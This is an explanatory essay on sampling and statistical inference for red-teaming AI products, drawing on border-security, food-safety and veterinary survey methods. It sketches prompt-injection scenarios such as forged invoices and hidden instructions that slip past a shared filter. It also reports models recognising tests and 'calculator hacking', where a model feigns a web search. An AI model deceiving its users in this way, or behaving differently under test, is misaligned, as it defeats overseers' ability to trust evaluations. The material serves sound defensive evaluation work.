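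In fiscal year 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests of one scenario at larger airports to see whether fake bombs in carry-on bags would get through. If those airports were chosen at random, the results can also apply to larger airports that weren't tested. They can't apply to small airports, which couldn't have been chosen, or to bombs hidden in shoes.

### Why the draw matters more than the number of tests

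GAO calculated that 85 border sites chosen at random would be enough to estimate the national detection rate to within 10 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. The testers never ran more than 42 operations in a year, so they could not have produced a new estimate each year. Their budget of $1 million for five years also had to pay for other kinds of covert test. But over eight years they ran far more than 85 operations and still had no national estimate.

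Air sites made up about half the list (324 of 655), but testers ran only 20 of the 144 operations there, and none before 2010. If detection is much better or worse at airports than elsewhere, the overall rate would be misleading, and more operations at road checkpoints would not correct it.

In a random draw, a badly run site is as likely to be picked as a well-run one. The sample then differs from the full list only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. Cutting the margin of error from ten points to five would take 243 sites, nearly three times as many.

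The length of the list matters much less. By the same calculation, the hypothetical company would need about 95 random tests to estimate the failure rate among its 8,000 targets to within 10 points, only ten more than the border agency would need for its 655 sites. Those 95 tests would cover just over 1 per cent of the company's targets, while the border testers covered 13 per cent of their sites, so a high coverage figure is a poor guide to how much a programme has learned.

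### What 12 passes can rule out

Suppose the red team randomly draws 12 of the 180 products outside the company's top 20, with each product equally likely to be drawn. It tries the same attack on all 12, and every one passes. The best single estimate is that none of the 180 has the failure, but the draw may have missed products that do.

If 12 products drawn at random from 180 all pass, the red team can calculate how many of the 180 could still have the failure. If 38 had it, the chance of drawing all 12 from the other 142 would be 142/180 × 141/179 × … × 131/169, or 5.2 per cent. If 39 had it, the chance would be 4.8 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the team rules out any number that gives a chance below 5 per cent, so up to 38 of the 180 products (21 per cent) could still have the failure.

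This assumes that a test never misses a failure. Vets face the same problem when they test a sample of animals for disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives Cameron and Baldock's version of the calculation, which allows for imperfect tests. If test sensitivity is 0.6, a product with the failure passes 40 per cent of the time, and the limit rises to 65 of the 180 products, or 36 per cent.

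*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions with disease surveys* uses a simpler formula that ignores the length of the list. If a share p of products has the failure and the test raises no false alarms, the chance of 12 passes is (1 − 0.6p)¹². This equals 5 per cent when p is about 37 per cent, which is close to the exact answer. Sensitivity is usually a guess, and the formula makes it easy to try other values. If sensitivity were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the limit would be 74 per cent.

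Even with perfect tests, the red team would need 50 random passes to rule out the failure in nine or more of the 180 products (5 per cent). That is more than its budget for the year. Nor can it be certain that no product has the failure. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that proving a population free of an infection would require a perfect test of every member.

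The stratified draw that the company actually uses gives even less reassurance about its low-risk products. The table shows the limit for each stratum if all 12 products pass and the tests are perfect.

| Stratum | Products | Tests, all passed | Products that could still have the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 6 | 10 (33%) |
| Middle | 60 | 4 | 30 (50%) |
| Low | 90 | 2 | 69 (77%) |

Each limit applies to only one stratum, so the company should not add the limits together. It accepted weak evidence about the low stratum in return for more tests where a failure would do more harm. It can still draw useful conclusions about the high stratum, but it has almost no basis for conclusions about the other 150 products.

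A failure among the 12 tested products does not prove that the problem is common. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about disease surveys. If every sample is negative, surveyors can conclude that the disease is rarer than some threshold, but a positive sample does not show that it is more common than that. Even if only one of the 180 products had the failure, a simple lottery for 12 tests would have a 6.7 per cent chance of picking it.

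### Weighting the results

In the earlier stratified example, weighting turned nine failures among 32 tested products into an estimate of 31 failing products out of 200. That estimate is imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in which products were selected, is about 16 products. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from nine, the number of failing products the red team has already found, to about 60. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the low stratum as free of failures when only two of its 90 products were tested.

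The red team must also be clear about what it is counting. If it draws products at random and then uses a threat model to choose the attack on each, the weighted result estimates how many products would fail the attack its testers consider best, but not how many of the 8,000 targets would fail, because the testers avoided targets they expected to be dull.

To estimate that number, they would also have to draw the target at random and multiply the two chances of selection. A product in the high stratum has a one in five chance of selection, and each of its 40 targets would then have a one in 40 chance, so one test would represent 5 × 40 = 200 targets. In the low stratum, one test would represent 45 × 40 = 1,800. A single failure there would add more than a fifth of the whole list to the estimate, so a company with 12 random tests should probably count products instead.

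### How much risk-based choices overstate the rate

Six (30 per cent) of the 20 products chosen by risk failed. Someone who applied that rate to all of the company's products would expect 60 to fail, almost twice the weighted estimate.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes the results of countries' random and targeted checks for pesticide residues side by side, which gives an idea of how large the overstatement can be. For 2024, EFSA (2026) reports that 1.2 per cent of 9,842 samples from an EU-coordinated programme broke the rules, compared with 1.8 per cent of 86,449 samples that countries took under their own procedures and 3.6 per cent of 39,433 samples from increased import controls.

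The coordinated programme takes random samples of the foods Europeans eat most, according to EFSA's *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food*. National inspectors concentrate on products that are likely to contain residues or have broken the rules before. Combining the national and import samples would give a rate of about 2.4 per cent, twice the rate in the random samples. There are nearly 13 times as many of these samples as random ones, but the larger number only makes the rate more precise for the kinds of products selected for testing, not for the foods Europeans eat most.

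Some of the gap may come from differences in the foods tested, since the random programme leaves out less common ones. The comparison is still a useful warning for an AI company. Its gap could be much larger, because food inspectors mostly look for the same kind of fault everywhere, while a red team also chooses the attack it thinks will work.

### Why flaws travel further than passes

Red teams can learn about untested products without random sampling. A flaw in a shared filter may affect every product that uses it, whether the team found the flaw by random selection, by risk score or by accident.

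A pass on one product is weaker evidence about other products than a failure is. An attack usually has to get past several defences, such as the filter, the model, the product's permissions and the staff who approve its actions, and any one of them can stop it. If the attack succeeds, the red team learns that every defence in its way failed, including any that other products share. But a failed attack may have been stopped by a defence that other products lack.

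Suppose the invoice product reads a forged bill and prepares the payment, but passes the test because an accountant notices the odd bank details and cancels it. A purchasing assistant with the same model and filter but no accountant might have paid. Even products with the same parts can have different instructions, and one might pass only because its instructions tell it to ignore requests inside documents.

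A failure in one product doesn't necessarily carry over to the others either. Suppose testers get a hidden instruction past a filter that 90 products share and make the support assistant reveal a customer's record. The red team replays the same text through the filter in the other 89 products, and it gets through in 83. The remaining six use a stricter setting. Of the 84 products with the weak filter, only 25 can read private records. The red team can report a filter flaw in 84 products, a possible leak in 25 and a proven leak in one. It would be wrong to report that all 90 leak customer data or to treat the support assistant as an isolated case.

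The replay is needed because an attack that works on an AI system once can fail when repeated, as happened in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, so a few failed replays are weak evidence that a product is safe. A fault in ordinary software, such as a connector that never checks who is asking for a record, is the most likely to carry over to other products, because the same code with the same settings should behave the same way in each of them.

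The red team should leave products it finds by replay out of its estimated failure rate. A failing product drawn at random from the middle stratum is already weighted to count as 15, so adding all the similar products testers found afterwards would count some of them twice.

### Products that resemble one another

Shared parts can also make a set of tests less informative. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that animals from the same herd tend to resemble each other, so testing ten cows from one farm reveals less about a region than testing ten cows from all over it. Researchers can allow for this with the design effect:

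D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of animals tested per herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 for no more alike than animals from different herds to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of tests by D gives the equivalent number of independent tests. In one of Stevenson's examples, researchers want to know how many households still use a donated stove. They visit all 75 households in each village they choose, and ρ is 0.2. They need 96 villages, or 7,200 households, but about 450 households would be enough if they picked them individually from the whole province.

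The company would have this problem if it saved effort by drawing three filters at random and testing four products that use each one. If ρ were 0.5, D would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 12 tests would give about as much information as five independent ones. If all 12 passed, up to nearly half of the products could still have the failure, rather than about a fifth, even with perfect tests. Stevenson says values above 0.4 are uncommon for the diseases and other outcomes researchers usually study, but copies of one filter are probably more alike than cows in a herd.

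Drawing the 12 products one at a time from the full list avoids the problem. Some of them may share a filter, but the earlier limits still hold because every set of 12 was equally likely to be drawn.

### Comparing years when the targets changed

In the border programme, a change in targets could easily look like a change in performance. All 20 of its operations in fiscal year 2008 were at seaports. In 2009 it ran 42, with 24 at checkpoints, 16 at land crossings and two at seaports. GAO says success rates differed between types of site but had to leave the figures out of its public report.

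Suppose officers caught the smuggled material 80 per cent of the time at seaports, 70 per cent at land crossings and 50 per cent at checkpoints in both 2008 and 2009. The overall rate would still have fallen from 80 per cent to 59 per cent. A manager who saw only the overall rates would think that officers had become much worse at detection.

The usual remedy is to calculate a rate for each type of target and combine them in the same proportions every year. This works only if testers visit every type. In 2009 the testers visited no air sites, so no method could have produced a national rate for that year.

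Planning the mix in advance is better than correcting it later. The EU-coordinated pesticide programme samples the same foods every three years to follow trends, according to EFSA's *Pesticides residues in food*. An analyst can therefore compare 2023 with 2020 knowing that the same foods were sampled in both years. A company could similarly test the same kinds of product every year, using the same attack disguised differently each time.

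Comparing organisations is harder because each has its own reasons for choosing targets. *The 2023 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* warns against using national programmes to compare countries directly, because countries differ in diet, imports and what their laboratories can test for. A country that tries harder to find bad food may therefore appear to have worse food.

### Comparing teams that test differently

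Two teams can attack the same product and still get results that can't be compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine how researchers compare attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a forbidden response. In one study they criticise, a new attack succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and an older one on 31 per cent, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try.

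Repeated attempts can make one test's reported failure rate much higher than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model, up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. The model gave a forbidden answer at least once to 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study of the same model tried each request once and reported 31 per cent. The two studies used different judges and settings, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

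The company could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose an attack works on 5 per cent of attempts, and one tester tries it once while another tries it ten times. The first will report success 5 per cent of the time and the second about 40 per cent. The second tester may look more skilled, or the product they tested may look less safe.

The person or program that judges the answers can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and an automated judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are still 60 per cent for the first system and 46 per cent for the second. This can happen if the judge catches 90 per cent of the first system's real failures but also flags 30 per cent of its harmless answers as failures, while the figures for the second are 76 and 16 per cent. The company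 can check for this bias by having a person mark a sample of answers from each product.

GAO reports that staff in TSA's Inspection office must decide before testing begins which results they will exclude, such as those from a screener who has encountered the same test item before. Otherwise, someone could drop inconvenient results afterwards and find a reason for each.

### Sound and unsound public claims

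Suppose the company's 12 tests in a simple lottery all looked for leaks of customer records, and all 12 products passed. Its press office might want to write: "Random testing has shown that our AI products do not leak customer data." A statement that the results support would be longer:

"We drew 12 products at random from 180 and used one type of attack on each to try to extract customer records. None of the attacks succeeded. We estimate that such a test misses 40 per cent of failures, so up to 65 of the 180 products could still be vulnerable to this type of attack. The draw left out our 20 riskiest products. We tested those separately and found serious failures in six."

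The press office's version generalises from one attack to all possible leaks, and from 12 products to every product the company has. It also leaves out the six failures. An opponent could misuse the same results by announcing that 30 per cent of the company's AI products are unsafe, when that is the rate only among the 20 products the red team expected to be worst.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, which helps explain why the longer statement is safer. "None of the 12 attacks succeeded" is descriptive, and the test log is enough to support it. "Up to 65 of the 180 could have the failure" is inferential, so it also needs a random draw and an estimate of test sensitivity. "Our products are safe" is evaluative, so it needs a further argument that resisting this attack is a good measure of safety. No sample size can supply that argument.

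That argument can fail even in published research. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed one study that treated requests for tips on adult dating apps as harmful, and so counted an ordinary helpful answer as a successful attack. They judged that only one of the study's ten requests about political activities would lead to a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

TSA itself made an unsound claim to the White House budget office, OMB. According to GAO, TSA reported the airports' own test results to OMB every quarter as a measure of screeners' performance, including checkpoint results that did not match those of headquarters teams. In October 2018, TSA told OMB that it was reviewing the quality of the results and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020. GAO analyzed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 alone, so the problem was not a shortage of tests.

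## What failed attacks show about a tested product

A single successful attack proves that a failure exists. If the support assistant pays an undue refund to a fictional customer, the tester knows it can do so, at least in that version and for that kind of account. An unsuccessful attack proves much less, because the tester may have picked the wrong words or given up one message too early, or the same message might have worked if she had sent it again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that significantly more requests eventually produced a harmful answer when they were repeated.

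The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, accepts this but argues that testers can still put an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a bug. They can calculate the simplest such bound from the number of attempts alone.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get an undue refund, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

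(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. The same steps give a limit of about 3/n for any large number of attempts n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty failed attempts give a limit of about 10 per cent, and 3,000 give about 0.1 per cent.

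The rule holds only if the attempts are independent. Trying each of 30 prompts ten times gives 300 attempts, but they may reveal little more than 30 would. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small models on variations of school maths problems and found that a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. If the assistant's failures cluster similarly, the testers could easily have missed the few prompts that cause them, and the limit is closer to 10 per cent than to 1.

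The limit also depends on how many successful attacks the testers notice. If they miss 40 per cent, it rises to 3 ÷ (300 × 0.6), or 1.7 per cent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding none put the rate of any new kind below about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000, but only if the audit would reliably spot a single instance.

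### From 300 attempts to a million uses

A product with a failure rate below the 1 per cent limit can still do a lot of harm. Suppose it fails once in every 100,000 uses. The chance of seeing a failure in 300 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so the testers would almost certainly miss it. If customers use the product a million times a day, it fails ten times a day on average.

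Testers would need 300,000 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000. Developers can run automated checks on roughly that scale. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 artificial prompts. An unannounced test of that size would be hard to hide from the people who watch the logs.

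Three hundred failed attempts cannot rule out a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why attacks are a poor sample of use

These calculations treat a red-team attempt as a typical use of the product. Testers who try to cause failures should cause more than customers do, so the real rate may be well below the limit, but only for failures that testers think of provoking. A customer may paste in a whole spreadsheet or share a name with another customer, and attacks on the refund system would not show how the product responds.

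Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared two ways of predicting how a new model would behave after release. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took ordinary conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

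Three of the six cases where the difficult prompts gave the wrong result involved extremist content. Those prompts produced no extremist content from either GPT-5 or its successor GPT-5.1, so a tester using only them would have missed that its rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and OpenAI was testing its own method on its own models. Some estimates based on the ordinary conversations were also far off. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

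The rule of three also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a fraudster who reads each refusal and rewrites his email improves his chances as he goes. He may also use a trick that nobody had published when the red team ran its test. The red team can't use three hundred failures with old tricks to set an upper limit on how often a new one will work.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. This should be less of a problem for an unannounced test that looks like ordinary traffic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is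 safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a failed attack if they can measure how close it came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this by estimating the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, even when the model nearly always refuses. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

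Suppose testers measure 1,000 prompts. About one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of the 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase.

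| Number of prompts | Chance for the worst prompt | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | −2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.78 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

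They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models by asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. That is useful for telling a remote risk from a serious one, but a forecast of 1 in 60 would be compatible with anything from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6.

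The forecasts also depend on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same source. In the experiment, another model wrote both sets, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals. Most of the forecasts estimated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. The researchers could calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. A company that rents its model may not have access to those probabilities. Without them, it would have to send each prompt many times, and could not measure a one-in-a-million chance at a reasonable cost.

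In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, because the scores of common prompts don't reflect it. They propose training the model until its failures follow the line more closely. In a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. However, only developers can use this remedy, since a red team cannot retrain the product it is testing.

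The number of attack prompts that eventually work when repeated depends on how the chance of success varies among them, as well as on the average. Suppose 100 prompts succeed 1 per cent of the time on average. If each has a 1 per cent chance, about 63 will work at least once in 100 tries each. If one always works and the others never do, the same number of tries will yield only one working prompt. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate this variation before predicting the effect of more attempts. Their method assumes that each prompt's chance stays fixed, so it doesn't cover attackers who rewrite a prompt after each refusal.

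Some newer methods make the failure more common, measure it and then work back to the original rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes doing this by creating unsafe versions of a model. The resulting estimates matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training and reverse the change the training made. Their estimates were within a factor of three of the reference values for 37 of 41 targets. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

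The method needs full access to both versions of the model, which a company that rents a model rarely has. It also estimates how often a failure occurs only if someone has already defined that failure, and it may miss some forms of it. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post about a similar method, gave the example of a model that can insult people in two ways. If the adjustment makes "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, the estimate will leave out the second insult.

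### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Testers can also estimate how likely they are to find a type of failure that nobody has seen. Suppose they send 300 randomly chosen customer emails from last month to a staging copy of the support assistant and record 20 failures of eight types. The assistant mentions another customer's order seven times, pays a refund that isn't owed five times and closes a complaint without answering it three times. The other five types appear once each.

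The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of attempts. Here it is 5/300, so the next email has about a 1.7 per cent chance of revealing a new type. The reasoning is that the next email should be about as likely to reveal a new type as any one of these 300 would be to someone who had seen only the other 299. Five of the 300 would do so, because each produced a type of failure that no other email did.

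The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of a forest's animals belong to species they have not yet caught. Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with random inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, 447 paths through the code had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would follow a new path. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

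The fuzzer never crashed the library. If Böhme had counted only crashes, his estimate would have been zero, which is far too confident. He counted paths instead, and any new kind of crash would have counted as a new path, so his estimate was also an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash. A red team that finds no failures in 300 attempts should either use the rule of three or, like Böhme, count a wider range of behaviour, such as the different sequences of tools the assistant uses.

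Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate to software developers as a cautious limit because it errs on the high side on average. This gives limited protection, since the estimate can still be too low in any one case. When they simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 50 user reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 per cent and the true chance of meeting a new bug averaged 7.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 43 per cent of the simulations.

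Testers who want a firm limit also have to allow for how often they check it. If they recalculate after every batch and stop as soon as the figure is low enough, they are likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit that stays valid however often testers check it. On records of real work by coding agents, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checks.

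### When testers adapt to what they find

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that testers draw their inputs at random, but red teams follow up anything interesting. Suppose the testers try each of their five one-off failures again, and all five recur. After 305 attempts, no failure type has appeared only once, so the estimate drops from 1.7 per cent to zero, even though the testers have learned nothing about the failures they haven't found.

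A tester can also make the estimate too high. If she abandons each attack as soon as it works and looks for something different, she will collect many one-off failures, which raise the estimate even if customers would rarely encounter any of them. The red team should calculate the estimate from the random emails alone and log follow-up attempts separately.

Böhme's fuzzer adapts too, since what it has found influences what it tries next. His estimates were still reasonably accurate for the six programs he studied, but the fuzzer could make sudden advances that the method did not predict. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, the method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7 per cent of the code's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83.3 per cent. Human testers can change direction even more abruptly, for example when a colleague tells them about a new trick.

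The result also depends on how testers sort failures. If they count undue refunds in English and in Spanish as different types, they will have more one-off types and a higher estimate. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. This would suit the hypothetical company, because each new type would then mean new work for its engineers.

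### Measuring test sensitivity

The earlier examples used a guess of 60 per cent for test sensitivity, the chance that a test finds a failure that is present. The company can measure sensitivity instead by planting flaws for its testers to find. Someone outside the red team can put 20 known flaws into staging copies of several products without telling the testers how many there are or where. Previously repaired flaws are good candidates because they are realistic, and an engineer can bring one back by restoring last year's instructions or switching off a filter rule.

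If the testers find 12 of the 20, their sensitivity is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 36 to 81 per cent. In the earlier example, where 12 randomly chosen products all passed, a sensitivity of 60 per cent meant that up to about 37 per cent of products could still have the failure. That limit would be 61 per cent if the sensitivity were 36 per cent, and 27 per cent if it were 81 per cent.

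Planting a flaw in a live product is riskier, because a criminal might find it before the testers do. The company could instead create a fictional customer whose record any account can open. A thief would gain nothing from it, and the control group could see whether the product team notices the flaw. Someone in the group has to make sure the record is deleted afterwards.

A single sensitivity figure can hide large differences between types of flaw. The 12 discoveries might include 11 of 12 planted filter flaws but only one of eight flaws that appear late in a long conversation. A pass would then be good evidence about the filter but almost none about long conversations. Planted flaws also tend to be ones that somebody already knows how to find, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high. Williams and colleagues had only limited evidence of their audit's sensitivity. The audit would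 have caught calculator hacking before release, but that was just one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

The company can also have a second team test the same version of a product without seeing the first team's results. It can then compare the two lists using the method it used to estimate how many AI products were missing from its registers. Suppose the first team finds 12 failures, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so its sensitivity is about 60 per cent. Dividing its 12 failures by 0.6 gives an estimated total of 20, including about four that both teams missed.

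As with the registers, the estimate is too low if both teams miss the same failures. Suppose the product has ten more failures that neither team knows how to look for. The two lists won't change, but the true total will be 30 rather than 20, and the first team's sensitivity only 40 per cent. Choosing teams with different skills makes this less likely. Two groups of security engineers will probably try similar attacks, whereas people who have worked on the refund desk may know how customers cheat.

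### How long a result lasts

A pass applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no test of GPT-5 could have found it, however sensitive. Misbehaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds varied more while one model was in service than from that model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation, and customers may also have started using the model differently.

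The red team should store each result with the versions of the model, instructions, filters and tools that it tested, so that when one of them changes, the team discards only the conclusions that depend on it.

Some changes will go unrecorded, because a supplier may update its model without telling customers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month of an important change that nobody records. The chance that no such change has happened is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, after six months and 28 per cent after a year. The company could reasonably let a pass expire after six months even if its records show no change, and sooner for a product that can move a lot of money. New attacks are another reason for a time limit, since they can defeat a product that has not changed.

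Test material can stay useful after the results it produced are out of date. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for the GPT-5 models from people's 2023 and 2024 conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. A red team can therefore keep a set of old customer emails and run them against each new version, as long as the team also adds recent ones.

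A test result that reveals a fault should stay valid for longer than a pass. If the assistant paid a refund that wasn't due in March and nobody has repaired the fault, the company has no reason to assume it has gone by September. A new model may have removed the fault by accident, but a few failed attempts to reproduce it would be weak evidence of that. If the original attack worked one time in 20, ten new attempts would all fail 60 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. The testers would need about 60 failed attempts to bring the rule-of-three limit down to the original 5 per cent.
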